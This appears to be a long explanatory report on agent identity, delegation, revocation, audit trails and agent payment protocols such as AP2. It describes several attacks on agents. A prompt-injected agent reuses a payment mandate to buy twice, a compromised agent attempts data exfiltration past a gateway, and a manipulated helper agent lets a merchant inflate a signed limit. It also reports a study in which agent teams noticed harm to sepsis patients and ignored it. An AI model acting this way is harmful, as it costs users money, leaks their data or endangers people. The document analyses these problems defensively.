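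Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and policy documents and rated only this approach as ready for production. They also stress that the certificate shows only that a trusted process is connected, not what the process will do next or what it has permission to do.

SPIFFE works well inside a company because the company controls the agents, the services and the authority that issues the certificates. A shop outside the company would have to decide whether to trust that authority. An IETF working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is developing standards for identifying processes across systems, and NIST describes WIMSE's work as an emerging addition to SPIFFE and OAuth.

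NIST's project also starts with agents inside organisations. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The standards they consider include SPIFFE and OAuth but not Web Bot Auth. That fits the project's initial scope, which excludes unknown agents from outside.

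The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, has since released a summary of them. NIST's blog post, which also draws on the responses, reports that companies and identity vendors agree that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. NIST plans to demonstrate how this can work with commercially available products. The results could help a company manage its own agents, but a shop won't learn much from them about a stranger's agent.

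### Agent cards

An agent can also describe itself in an agent card. The Agent2Agent protocol uses these cards to help agents find one another, and signing a card makes changes to it detectable. For Web Bot Auth, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a similar card in which an operator states the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys.

A card helps people find a contact or notice that an agent makes far more requests than its operator said it would. But a signature on the card shows only who made the statements, not whether they are true. An operator could describe a purchasing agent as a price-comparison tool and still sign the card correctly.

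| Evidence | What a successful check establishes | What the shop has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | A key published at a certain web address signed parts of the request | The operator's control of its address and keys |
| Trusted Agent Protocol signature | An agent registered with Visa declared that it was browsing or paying | Visa's approval process, and the agent's declaration |
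| SPIFFE certificate | A particular process met the issuer's conditions | The organisation that issued the certificate and the systems it runs on |
| Signed agent card | The card's contents have not changed since the operator signed them | The operator's description of its own agent |

### How widely sites and agents use signatures

Little public data exists on how many sites verify agents' signatures or how many agents send them. The closest evidence comes from a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding categories such as advertising servers. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* reports the results and describes the web as "not very" ready for agents.

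Search Engine Journal's *All you need to know about Cloudflare's Agent Readiness score* puts adoption of Web Bot Auth at "almost zero" outside Cloudflare's own properties. The figure counts sites that publish signing keys, which most shops have no reason to do unless they run agents themselves. It does not include sites that check the signatures on agents' requests, and a scan could easily miss those because a company such as Cloudflare may check signatures for them.

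Other standards for agents were also rare in April 2026. *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports that fewer than 15 sites in the scan offered either an MCP server card or an API catalogue, both of which help agents find a site's services. Yet automated traffic made up 57.4% of requests for web content in June 2026, according to a Cloudflare measure quoted in PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds*. That figure includes search crawlers and other bots as well as agents acting for people.

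### The case against identifying every agent

Flanagan's main concern is privacy. Websites and data brokers already track what people do online, but an agent's requests may also reveal what someone wants and why. A record of visits to airline websites shows an interest in travel, while an agent's instructions might show that the traveller has a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. If services could link agents to one another and to their users, they could combine these details across many sites.

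Some of the information that would settle a dispute is also sensitive. A signed summary of the user's goal could help a shop recognise an unauthorised purchase, but the shop would learn more about the customer. Even browsing may become less private. In Lohe and Allen's example of the Trusted Agent Protocol, a signed request shows that an agent has permission to browse a shop on behalf of a specific Visa cardholder.

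People who run their own agents could be especially easy to track. A large provider's signature covers many users, but an agent that signs from its owner's personal domain shows the same recognisable address everywhere. Changing the key doesn't help, because the address stays the same.

Identification could also exclude small developers. Web Bot Auth requires only a web address and a key, and Meunier and Major present it as cheaper than buying dedicated IP addresses. But sites may accept only agents that a large intermediary recognises. Cloudflare asks operators to register their key's address through its Verified Bots form, and Visa decides which agents enter its registry. Shops could reject a developer's agent that lacks such approval, even if it signs every request correctly.

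Finally, agents may not identify themselves at all. Meunier and Major designed their protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them, and they warn that a site can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person or a program. Some operators have a reason not to identify their agents. Flanagan notes that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some business models, so a site might block agents that declare themselves. Disputes over undeclared agents have already reached the courts.

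### Proving authority without naming the user

One reply to the privacy objection is that a service often doesn't need a full identity. As Flanagan points out, an agent can be authorized to act without the service knowing who authorized it. A news site selling an article, for example, needs to know that the payment is good and that the buyer approved the price, but it doesn't need the buyer's name.

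Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply a similar idea to the agent's operator. Their early draft would let a site confirm that an agent belongs to an approved group without learning which member it is:

1. The operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that it meets published conditions. These might include being a registered company, holding a domain name or paying $100.
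2. The anchor gives the operator a signed endorsement.
3. The agent contacts a moderator, a service run by the site or working with it. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to show that it has a valid endorsement.
4. The moderator issues an anonymous credential with a limit on its use, and the agent presents this on later visits.

The proof also contains a value that stays the same for a given moderator and period, so the agent can't use one endorsement to collect several credentials and exceed its limit. The site can't link two visits by the same agent from the credential alone, but it might still link them through IP addresses and other technical traces.

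Anonymity makes it harder to hold agents accountable. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that sites could not use the system to block a particular agent or audit its behaviour, and that an operator could obtain several credentials if registration were cheap and easy. The credential shows that the operator met an anchor's conditions, but it doesn't show that a user approved a particular action. It therefore suits an agent searching for shirts better than one buying them, since the shop may later need to find out which agent placed the order.

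The system would not remove the barrier for small developers either, because someone would still set the conditions for entry. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that many sites could rely on a few independent anchors, as sites already do for the certificates that secure web connections. A developer would then need fewer approvals, but a $100 fee or a requirement to form a company would still keep some people out.

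Undeclared agents are harder to deal with. Under Web Bot Auth, a shop can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signed one, and it could limit this to sensitive actions such as checkout. But an agent that operates a user's logged-in browser looks much like the user, and a shop that demanded signatures from everyone would turn away human customers. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is working on agent credentials that are bound to users' identities, but NIST describes that work as in its early phases.

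## Passing authority from one agent to another and tracing it back

An agent with a large task often hands parts of it to other agents, some of which belong to other companies. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. They may want a refund, but they can't tell which company's agent made the mistake.

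### Where the airline loses sight of the user

Suppose the user's agent is A and the agency's agent is B. The request reaches the airline in three hops:

1. The user gives A access to the agency and asks it for a cheap flight. A's provider has a record of both.
2. A asks B to book the flight. If the companies support token exchange, A can present a token that names both the user and A. B learns that the user wanted a cheap fare only if A mentions it.
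3. B books through the agency's own account with the airline. The airline can verify the agency and has a passenger name to print on the ticket, but it has no evidence that the passenger approved this fare.

The airline therefore cannot identify the user at the third hop. If A had used a shared API key at the agency, the user's identity would have been lost one hop earlier, at the agency.

OAuth can preserve more of the chain because a token can list earlier agents in nested "act" fields. The airline could then receive a token that names the user, A and B. But Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that nothing in these fields requires each agent to receive less authority than the one before.

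The chain also breaks if one company doesn't use OAuth. When Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed new standards work on tracing agents, Kieran Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on hops that rely on cookies, API keys or custom session tokens. A complete chain may still mean little to the airline if it comes from a company the airline has no agreement with. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an early draft, describes this problem. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying delegation over several hops, and consider this the central accountability gap.

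### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that authority passed on may become narrower but never wider. If P(i) is the set of permissions at hop i, then

P(i+1) ⊆ P(i)

For example, the user might allow agent A to search for flights, book flights and book hotels. A could then allow agent B to book flights but not to issue refunds, because A was never allowed to issue them itself. If every agent passes on only permissions it has, the last agent can't do anything the user didn't permit at the start.

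In Muruaga's model, a sub-agent gets only the permissions that both its parent's authority and its own role allow, but it is subject to the prohibitions of both, so prohibitions accumulate as authority is passed down. If agent A may not combine two actions, its sub-agent B may not combine them either.

An authorization server can enforce attenuation by issuing a narrower token at each hop. The agents then have to contact the server every time they delegate, and the airline has to trust that the server compared the old and new permissions correctly. Some token designs let the airline check for itself that no hop added permissions.

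### How macaroons prevent an agent from removing a restriction

Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that any holder can restrict further without asking the issuer. They use a keyed hash (HMAC), a function that turns a secret key and some text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key.

Suppose the airline issues a macaroon for the user's account:

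```text
t0 = HMAC(K,  "account 4821")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "economy class, under $600")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "flight 212 only")
```

1. The airline computes t0 with its secret key K and gives A the account identifier and t0.
2. A adds the restriction on class and price, using t0 as the key to compute t1. It gives B the identifier, the restriction and t1, but keeps t0 to itself.
3. B chooses a flight, adds a restriction of its own and computes t2.
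4. B presents the identifier, both restrictions and t2. The airline starts from K, recomputes the codes and checks that the last one matches. It then checks that the booking satisfies every restriction.

B can't delete the price limit or change it from $600 to $900, because B would need t0 to compute a valid code for either change.

Only someone who knows K can check a macaroon, so macaroons suit a service that checks tokens it issued itself. Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it unless one of the restrictions ties it to a particular holder. The codes don't show who added each restriction. A still has t0, so it isn't bound by B's limits and could book business class on its own.

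*AIP* (2026) proposes a protocol for agent identity that builds on Biscuit, a related token format. Biscuit uses public-key signatures, so a service can check the tokens without knowing the issuer's secret.

Cryptography also can't show that the first set of permissions suited the task. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with software that chooses permissions by matching them to the task's meaning. If that software chooses too broad a scope, the macaroon only stops later agents from broadening it further.

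### Permissions with different names

A computer can check that "book flights" belongs to the set "search flights, book flights" because the same words appear in both. But different companies may use different words. A's provider might call the permission "travel:book", the agency might call it "reservations.write" and the airline "ticket.issue". Software can't tell from these names whether the airline's permission is narrower than the agency's, and it might be broader if it also covers changes to other passengers' tickets.

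Someone therefore has to write a translation, which may drop restrictions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service would also accept that credential if the agent sent the summary to Bob.

To prevent this, any action the translated controls allow must also be allowed by the original policy when described in that policy's terms. Software can check this only if the policy and the tools' effects are both written in a suitable formal language and the translation between them is accurate. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with an "effect contract" that lists what it may access, send or change. Somebody would have to keep the contracts up to date, because a tool can start forwarding data to a new company without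 changing its name or inputs.

South and colleagues propose a more flexible approach, in which one agent describes its limits in plain language to another organisation's agent. The second agent interprets these limits in its own environment, confirms that its work stays within them and returns a receipt. The organisations then don't need to agree on names, but the first organisation has to trust the second agent's interpretation.

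Some limits, such as budgets and expiry dates, are easy to compare. *AIP*'s simplest profile requires every implementation to write limits on tools, budget, number of hops and expiry in exactly the same form, but two companies may still use different names for the same tool.

### How a $600 budget can allow $1,800 of spending

Suppose agent A has $600 for a trip and asks three sub-agents to book a flight, a hotel and a car. It doesn't know how the costs will divide, so it caps each sub-agent at $600. Every cap satisfies the attenuation rule, because none is higher than A's own limit. But together the sub-agents can spend $1,800.

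Attenuation checks each sub-agent's permissions against its parent's, but not against those of other sub-agents. That is enough for file access, because any number of agents can read the same file, but not for a shared budget, which shrinks with each payment. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that two agents can hold the same narrow permission when only one of them may use the last remaining unit of the budget.

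A budget written into a token may not solve the problem. In *AIP*, the budget is a ceiling for that token, and the service that checks the token doesn't add up what the agent has spent. The protocol leaves that to the software that runs the agents. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) has a stricter rule that a sub-agent's budget may not exceed what remains of its parent's. But if A grants all three budgets before anyone spends anything, each can still be $600 unless each grant reduces A's balance.

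| Remedy | How it keeps the total at $600 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Split the budget | A gives out shares that add up to no more than $600 | One agent may run short while another has money left |
| Shared counter | Each agent reserves money from a single balance before buying | Every agent has to reach the counter and use it |
| Session-wide limit | A gateway counts what all the agents in a session use | It may miss spending in other sessions or outside the gateway |

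Agent A might split the budget among its sub-agents, with $300 for the flight, $200 for the hotel and $100 for the car. The sub-agents don't need to coordinate afterward, which helps if they belong to different companies. But the hotel agent then can't book a $220 hotel, even if the flight cost only $250. A could move the spare money, but first it has to be sure that the flight agent hasn't spent it, which is difficult if that agent has crashed or lost its connection.

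A shared counter lets the sub-agents divide the money as they go. Checking the balance and reserving money must be one indivisible step, or two agents could see the same $600 and both spend it.

Failed connections complicate this. If the hotel agent's request times out, the hotel may or may not have taken the booking. Releasing the reserved money could lead to overspending, while holding it indefinitely could block the rest of the trip. Ordinary software can retry with the same request number so the hotel recognises a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may instead change its plan after a timeout, perhaps by splitting the booking or using another website, and the request number would no longer match.

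**Setting limits for a whole session.** In Muruaga's design, a gateway outside the model checks each action against a record of the session. It sets ceilings on

- the number of delegation hops,
- the total potential damage,
- irreversible actions,
- the sensitivity of data,
- combinations of actions across different domains, and
- computing cost.

None of these is a dollar limit on purchases, but a gateway could track one in a similar way. A sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used, so delegating a task doesn't reset the count.

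Muruaga proves that the damage an agent could do can't increase from one agent to the next, but the proof covers only a single chain. For the same to hold with three sub-agents working in parallel, the gateway would also have to count their purchases toward the same total and decide on them one at a time.

In Muruaga's tests, 99 delegation scenarios with two to eight hops all gave the expected result. When an agent attempted three transfers under a limit of two, the gateway blocked the excess transfer. Muruaga designed these tests, and no outside team attacked the system.

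The gateway can also use the session record to block harmful combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside the company. To test this, Muruaga simulated a compromised agent by inserting an attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one. In four simulated settings, attempts to send data out succeeded 75–100% of the time without the gateway and never succeeded with it. But the gateway also blocked some legitimate work, which lowered the share of user tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points without such approvals.

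The gateway is much weaker against a single harmful action that the agent has permission to take. On another benchmark, 60.4% of these "direct harm" attacks succeeded. The gateway also does not keep a record of past actions between sessions, so an attacker could read a document in one session and send it in another. An agent booking a trip over several days would also need a budget record that lasts longer than one session.

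### Withdrawing authority when an agent has several sources

Suppose the flight agent and the hotel agent both let a payment agent charge the user's card. The user then cancels the flight search. The payment agent should lose the authority it received from the flight agent, but it still needs to pay for the hotel.

Zhou and Zhang's November 2026 review describes a rule for such cases from a system called VERA. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorization remains valid. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define this precisely. They draw the agents as points in a graph, G, with an arrow (or edge) for each delegation. If reach(G) is the set of agents that authority can reach from a trusted starting point, then withdrawing delegation e should remove

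reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

This is the set of agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none afterward. For the cancelled flight search, the set is empty because the payment agent still has authority through the hotel agent, and the receipts agent still has it through the payment agent.

Simpler revocation methods can remove too much authority or too little. Revoking the payment agent and everything below it would stop the hotel booking. Revoking only agents within one company could leave a sub-agent at another company active after it had lost its only source of authority.

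When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the software has to delete all of them before working out who still has authority. Suppose the user cancels the whole trip, which withdraws both delegations to the payment agent. If the software considers each withdrawal separately, the other path still appears valid each time, so no agent loses authority. Liu and colleagues tested almost 40,000 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated graphs and found that considering the withdrawals in a set separately left some agents wrongly active about 21% of the time.

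They also replayed workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. In all 320 cases where a shared agent lost one source of authority but still had another, VERA kept the agent active, while revoking the whole branch removed it. This mostly follows from how the methods work. The test shows that software can apply the rule to real agent frameworks, but the workflows were controlled examples and don't show how often companies face the problem.

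In VERA, one valid path is enough, so it doesn't suit a company that requires two managers to approve a payment. The graph also has to represent one specific permission. If the flight agent had allowed the payment agent to buy airline tickets and the hotel agent had allowed it only to pay hotels, the payment agent should lose only the first permission when the flight agent's authority is revoked.

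The rule identifies which agents should lose authority, but a revocation message still has to reach them. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the number of actions that could be taken before revocation takes effect as v(TTL + δ), where v is the rate of actions, TTL is how long a service relies on saved permissions and δ is the delivery delay. An agent making one request per second could make 310 more if permissions last five minutes and the message takes ten seconds. Revocation also doesn't cancel a purchase request that the agent has already sent. Zhou and Zhang point out that cancelling it requires the cooperation of the service handling it.

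### Following the booking back to the instruction

Tracing the business-class ticket requires records from several companies. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each participant keep its own records, linked by a shared trace identifier that an investigator can use to find everything connected with the booking. Each record also refers to the event before it, so the investigator can reconstruct the order of events.

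They propose four types of record. Interaction records contain what the user said or approved, and delegation records contain the authority that one agent gave another. Action records show what happened at the service, and authorization transition records show changes in permissions, such as a new approval or a revocation. For the flight, the records might contain:

| Source | Type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
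| User's application | Interaction | "Book a cheap flight" |
| Agent A | Delegation | Agency may book one economy seat for under $600 |
| Agent B | Delegation | Airline's agent may book one seat, with no limit on class or price |
| Airline | Action | Non-cancellable business-class ticket |

The limit disappeared when B passed on the request, so an investigator would start with the agency. If A's record had also lacked the limit, the fault might lie with A. The records help establish what happened but don't stop the purchase, because Kühlewind and Birkholz leave real-time enforcement out of their design.

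The agency could be tempted to change its record after a complaint. A hash chain makes this easier to detect, because each entry in the log includes the hash, or fingerprint, of the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

If the agency changes record 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in record 6. But an agency that controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint or delete the last few records. Muruaga notes that the chain alone can't show whether records are missing from the end. The agency therefore needs to publish its latest fingerprint regularly or store it with someone else, so that others can check the log against it.

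Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest submitting important records to a transparency log, which outsiders can check and whose operator can only add entries. The log returns a receipt proving that the record existed when it was submitted. They also want an auditing service separate from the agent to prepare and sign the records. Their design can't force a dishonest airline to record what happened, and it can't expose a false story that every company agrees on.

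### Linking records without exposing the user

Flanagan raises the privacy risk that a trace identifier that helps an investigator could also help companies track the user. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their trace would also reveal which agents had taken part earlier and roughly how large the task was.

They suggest several protections:

- A log can store a hash of a conversation, with the conversation itself kept elsewhere.
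- Participants can encrypt trace identifiers so that only certain auditors can read them.
- Each service can receive a different identifier for the same user's task.

Each of these makes an investigation depend on someone who can reconnect the records. If the agency and the airline use different identifiers for a booking, for example, a third party has to know that the identifiers match. That party could be an independent auditor or the user's own provider, but the provider may be at fault. Some information still leaks, because even a log entry containing only a hash shows that something happened at a particular time.

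### The proposed IETF standards

The IETF has discussed this work under the name AUDIT. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session that could lead to a formal working group, and the IETF declined in July. Flanagan reports that an AUDIT session did take place at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November, but doesn't say whether the participants agreed to form a group.

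The proposal aims to let companies connect a user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions in force and the resulting actions. Its most recent architecture draft, from 7 September, suggests work on

- common formats for the four types of record,
- evidence about the software environment that produced a record,
- the use of transparency logs,
- a way for auditors to search records,
- advice on operating the system and protecting privacy, and
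- web headers or token fields to carry the trace from one company to the next.

Much of this would build on existing standards, including OAuth. The draft's field names are placeholders, so companies can't yet use it to build compatible systems. It is an individual submission that no working group has adopted, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it.

*Cross-Org Agent Delegation*, a related draft from August 2026, addresses authority that passes between organisations. Transaction Tokens for Agents, another individual draft, would carry the identities of the user and the agent through a series of calls. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* points out that these tokens don't provide a running balance, so they wouldn't solve the $600 problem.

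### When no agent is responsible for the whole task

A complete trace might show that every agent did what it was told and the result was still bad. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines how this can happen when agents share a task. It compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models from Anthropic.

In one experiment, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose which to favor. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each of whom worked on one part. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times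 per model.

With some models, teams of agents missed many more sepsis cases than a single agent did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. With the other two models, the differences were about 1 and 5 points.

However, more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

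Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Some agents saw the harm but ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job.

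Differences in these behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviors rather than assigning them at random. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. The table shows average improvements in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team.

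| Arrangement | Improvement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
| One coder appointed as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety specification and safety lead | 31.8 |

The safety lead was responsible for making the whole system meet the safety goal and could change any file to do so. Combining this role with a written specification worked most reliably. In the news experiment, the combination brought most models close to the single agent's score, although Opus 4.6 remained 8 points below.

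Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help either. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead helped teams running on Opus 4.1 produce more ethical proposals than a single agent did.

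The study covers only one company's models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and business goals. All the agents also worked in one team with shared files. A similar arrangement could help with the $600 trip if A gave one agent the job of checking total spending and the power to stop purchases. This approach would be harder for the business-class ticket, because the user's provider can't give its agent the power to change what the agency or the airline does.

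## Signed permissions for payments

Card payments are designed for a shopper who sees the item and the price and decides to buy at the moment of payment. The shop and the bank treat a card tap or a button click as approval of that particular purchase. When an agent pays, the person may have decided days earlier, before anyone knew the exact item or price. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), points out in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the customer's intent then becomes harder to see at the point of sale but more important to verify.

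Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) replaces the user's click with a mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. Google released version 0.1 in September 2025, mainly for purchases that the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify* explains that version 0.2 has checkout mandates and payment mandates, each of which can be open or closed. Many articles still use the older names of intent, cart and payment mandates.

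### Roles and mandates

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, puts together the order and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant sells the goods and checks that the agent may buy these particular items.
- The credential provider, which could be a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment after checking that the agent may use it.
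- The merchant payment processor takes the payment and checks that it belongs to this order.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

One company may play several of these roles. The trusted surface must run on ordinary software, without a language model, because the user relies on it to show accurately what they are signing. All other checks must also run in ordinary software, even if a merchant uses an AI model to talk to the agent.

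The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items. The payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the processor that the agent may pay for them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a companion standard for online orders. According to its documentation, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

An open mandate contains limits, such as a maximum price, and a closed mandate describes one actual purchase. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. If they will be away, they sign open mandates first, and the agent later signs closed ones that must stay within those limits.

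### Buying sneakers while the user is away

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition sneakers:

| | Open mandate (the limits) | Closed mandate (the purchase) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | One pair of this model in women's size 9, from Demo Merchant | One pair at $199, from Demo Merchant |
| Payment | At most $200, to Demo Merchant, for an order under the linked checkout mandate | $199 to Demo Merchant, from a card ending in 4242 |

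The open mandates expire after an hour. The purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example, and it then signs them. Each mandate names the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it.
2. The user leaves. The agent puts the sneakers in a cart, and the merchant signs the resulting order, which states the item and the price.
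3. The agent writes two closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed order, so they don't work for any other order.
4. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, compares the price with the $200 ceiling, confirms the payee and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant receives the token and both checkout mandates. It checks that this is the order it signed and that the item, the quantity and the shop match what the user approved.
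6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment.
7. The merchant signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

If a merchant can't tell whether an order fits the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase.

The credential provider enforces the price ceiling without having to know what the user is buying. The merchant checks the item without needing to see the ceiling, which it could use to raise its price. But this split leaves the merchant, which profits from the sale, to check the goods. If a dishonest merchant ignores the quantity limit, the payment side may not notice as long as the total stays under $200.

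The user may not control the key that signs the open mandates on their behalf. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface uses it to sign the mandate. In the other, the agent's provider shows the mandate to the user and signs it with the provider's own key, and the merchant trusts the provider to have obtained consent. The sneaker mandates use a key labelled as the agent provider's. A provider's signature is weaker evidence if the user later denies having approved the purchase, as with the provider-signed record in Luitel's design.

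### Turning a request into limits

If the shop had required a mandate, AP2 would have stopped the original shirt purchase, because the user would not have signed one permitting an order. A mandate with a $30 limit and a maximum quantity of one would also have blocked the $45 shirt and the order for three. This protection fails if the shop also accepts the agent's old access token without a mandate.

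Other requests are harder to express. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard limits cover the number of tickets and the price, but not how close the seats are to the stage. The agent could list every acceptable seat by its product code, or developers could define a new type of limit. A merchant or payment company has to refuse any mandate containing a type of limit it doesn't recognise, which is safe but makes new types useless until enough companies support them.

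The same applies to "a shirt for less than $30". The standard limit on items is a list of product codes, so the agent has to choose the acceptable shirts before the user leaves. Since limits are optional, the agent could omit the list, but then the user would be approving anything the shop sells for up to $30.

AP2 does not specify how the user's words become a draft mandate. The agent must state its understanding of the purchase to the user, who then approves the mandate. But neither type of mandate has a field for the original request, which Luitel's design would preserve. An investigator would have to get the request from the agent's provider.

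### One permission, two purchases

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions instead of its principal's. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent it, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. The signatures and limits are supposed to contain the damage if someone takes control of the agent.

The rule against using an open mandate twice doesn't fit this approach, because it relies on the agent to follow it. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present it again unless it gets a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. The documentation assigns this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", which is the language model. A hijacked agent could ignore the rule and buy the $199 sneakers twice within the hour, signing a new closed mandate for each order. Each order would be under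 the $200 ceiling, but the user would pay $398 in total.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | What version 0.2 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Item, quantity and shop | Merchant | Must check |
| Price of one purchase | Credential provider and network | Must check |
| Match between payment and order | Payment processor | Must check |
| Total budget for repeated purchases | Credential provider and network | Must add up past payments if the mandate sets a budget |
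| Second purchase with a one-time mandate | Credential provider, network or processor | May reject |

Payment companies can therefore prevent the second purchase, but they aren't required to. The $600 travel budget had the same problem. A company can catch the second purchase only if it has a record of the first. If the agent could pay through two credential providers, each might see only one purchase, and the card network would have to detect the duplicate.

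A developer could probably close this gap under the current rules by limiting each payment mandate to one use. AP2 has an optional limit on how many times an agent may use a mandate. If the limit is set, companies that check the mandate must count its uses, which is otherwise optional. But the agent drafts the mandate, so the provider would need ordinary software, rather than the agent, to add the limit every time.

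Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested what happens when nobody keeps track of past use. The four researchers work at eBay and published their study in February 2026, before version 0.2. They compared two simulated checking services. The baseline checked only a mandate's signature and expiry date. Their own service added two checks:

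- It compared the task, agent, merchant and permitted action with those in the mandate.
- It recorded a random number from each mandate and refused any number it had already seen.

The new service stopped all of the attacks with no false alarms, and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions per second. The baseline stopped none of them. When Lan and colleagues removed one check at a time, they found that the record of used numbers stopped an attacker from repeating a payment but not from redirecting it to another merchant. The comparison of details stopped redirected payments but not repeated ones.

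The scores of 0% and 100% mostly follow from the design, since the baseline had no check that could detect these attacks. The added delay is the more useful result, because it suggests that payment companies could enforce single use without slowing payments much.

Version 0.2 ties each payment to a particular order, which solves much of the redirection problem. Reuse is harder to stop than in the simulation, because a hijacked agent can sign a new closed mandate with a new random number. To block the second pair of sneakers, a payment company would have to keep a record of each open mandate it had seen until that mandate expired.

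It would also have to handle two requests that arrive at the same time. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the money first, as with the shared counter for the travel budget. The payment system then accepts a credential that works once, for one exact transaction. The proposal comes from ChainIT, a company that sells such a system.

### Attacks that leave every signature valid

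An attacker who can influence what goes into a mandate may not need to reuse or forge one. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 and catalogued 48 threats. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one configuration and built five demonstrations that together covered all eight.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50, and a dishonest merchant gets $80:

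1. The shopping agent has a helper agent that compares draft mandates with the user's request. A software update changes its instructions, and it now accepts a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify one.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of room at checkout.
3. The merchant's quote gives a price range of $50 to $80 and doesn't say who will receive the money. The agent copies the range into the mandate and sets no limit on the payee.
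4. The helper agent accepts the explanation and gives no warning. The trusted surface shows the $80 ceiling as room for checkout costs, and the user approves it.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid and the price is within the signed limit.

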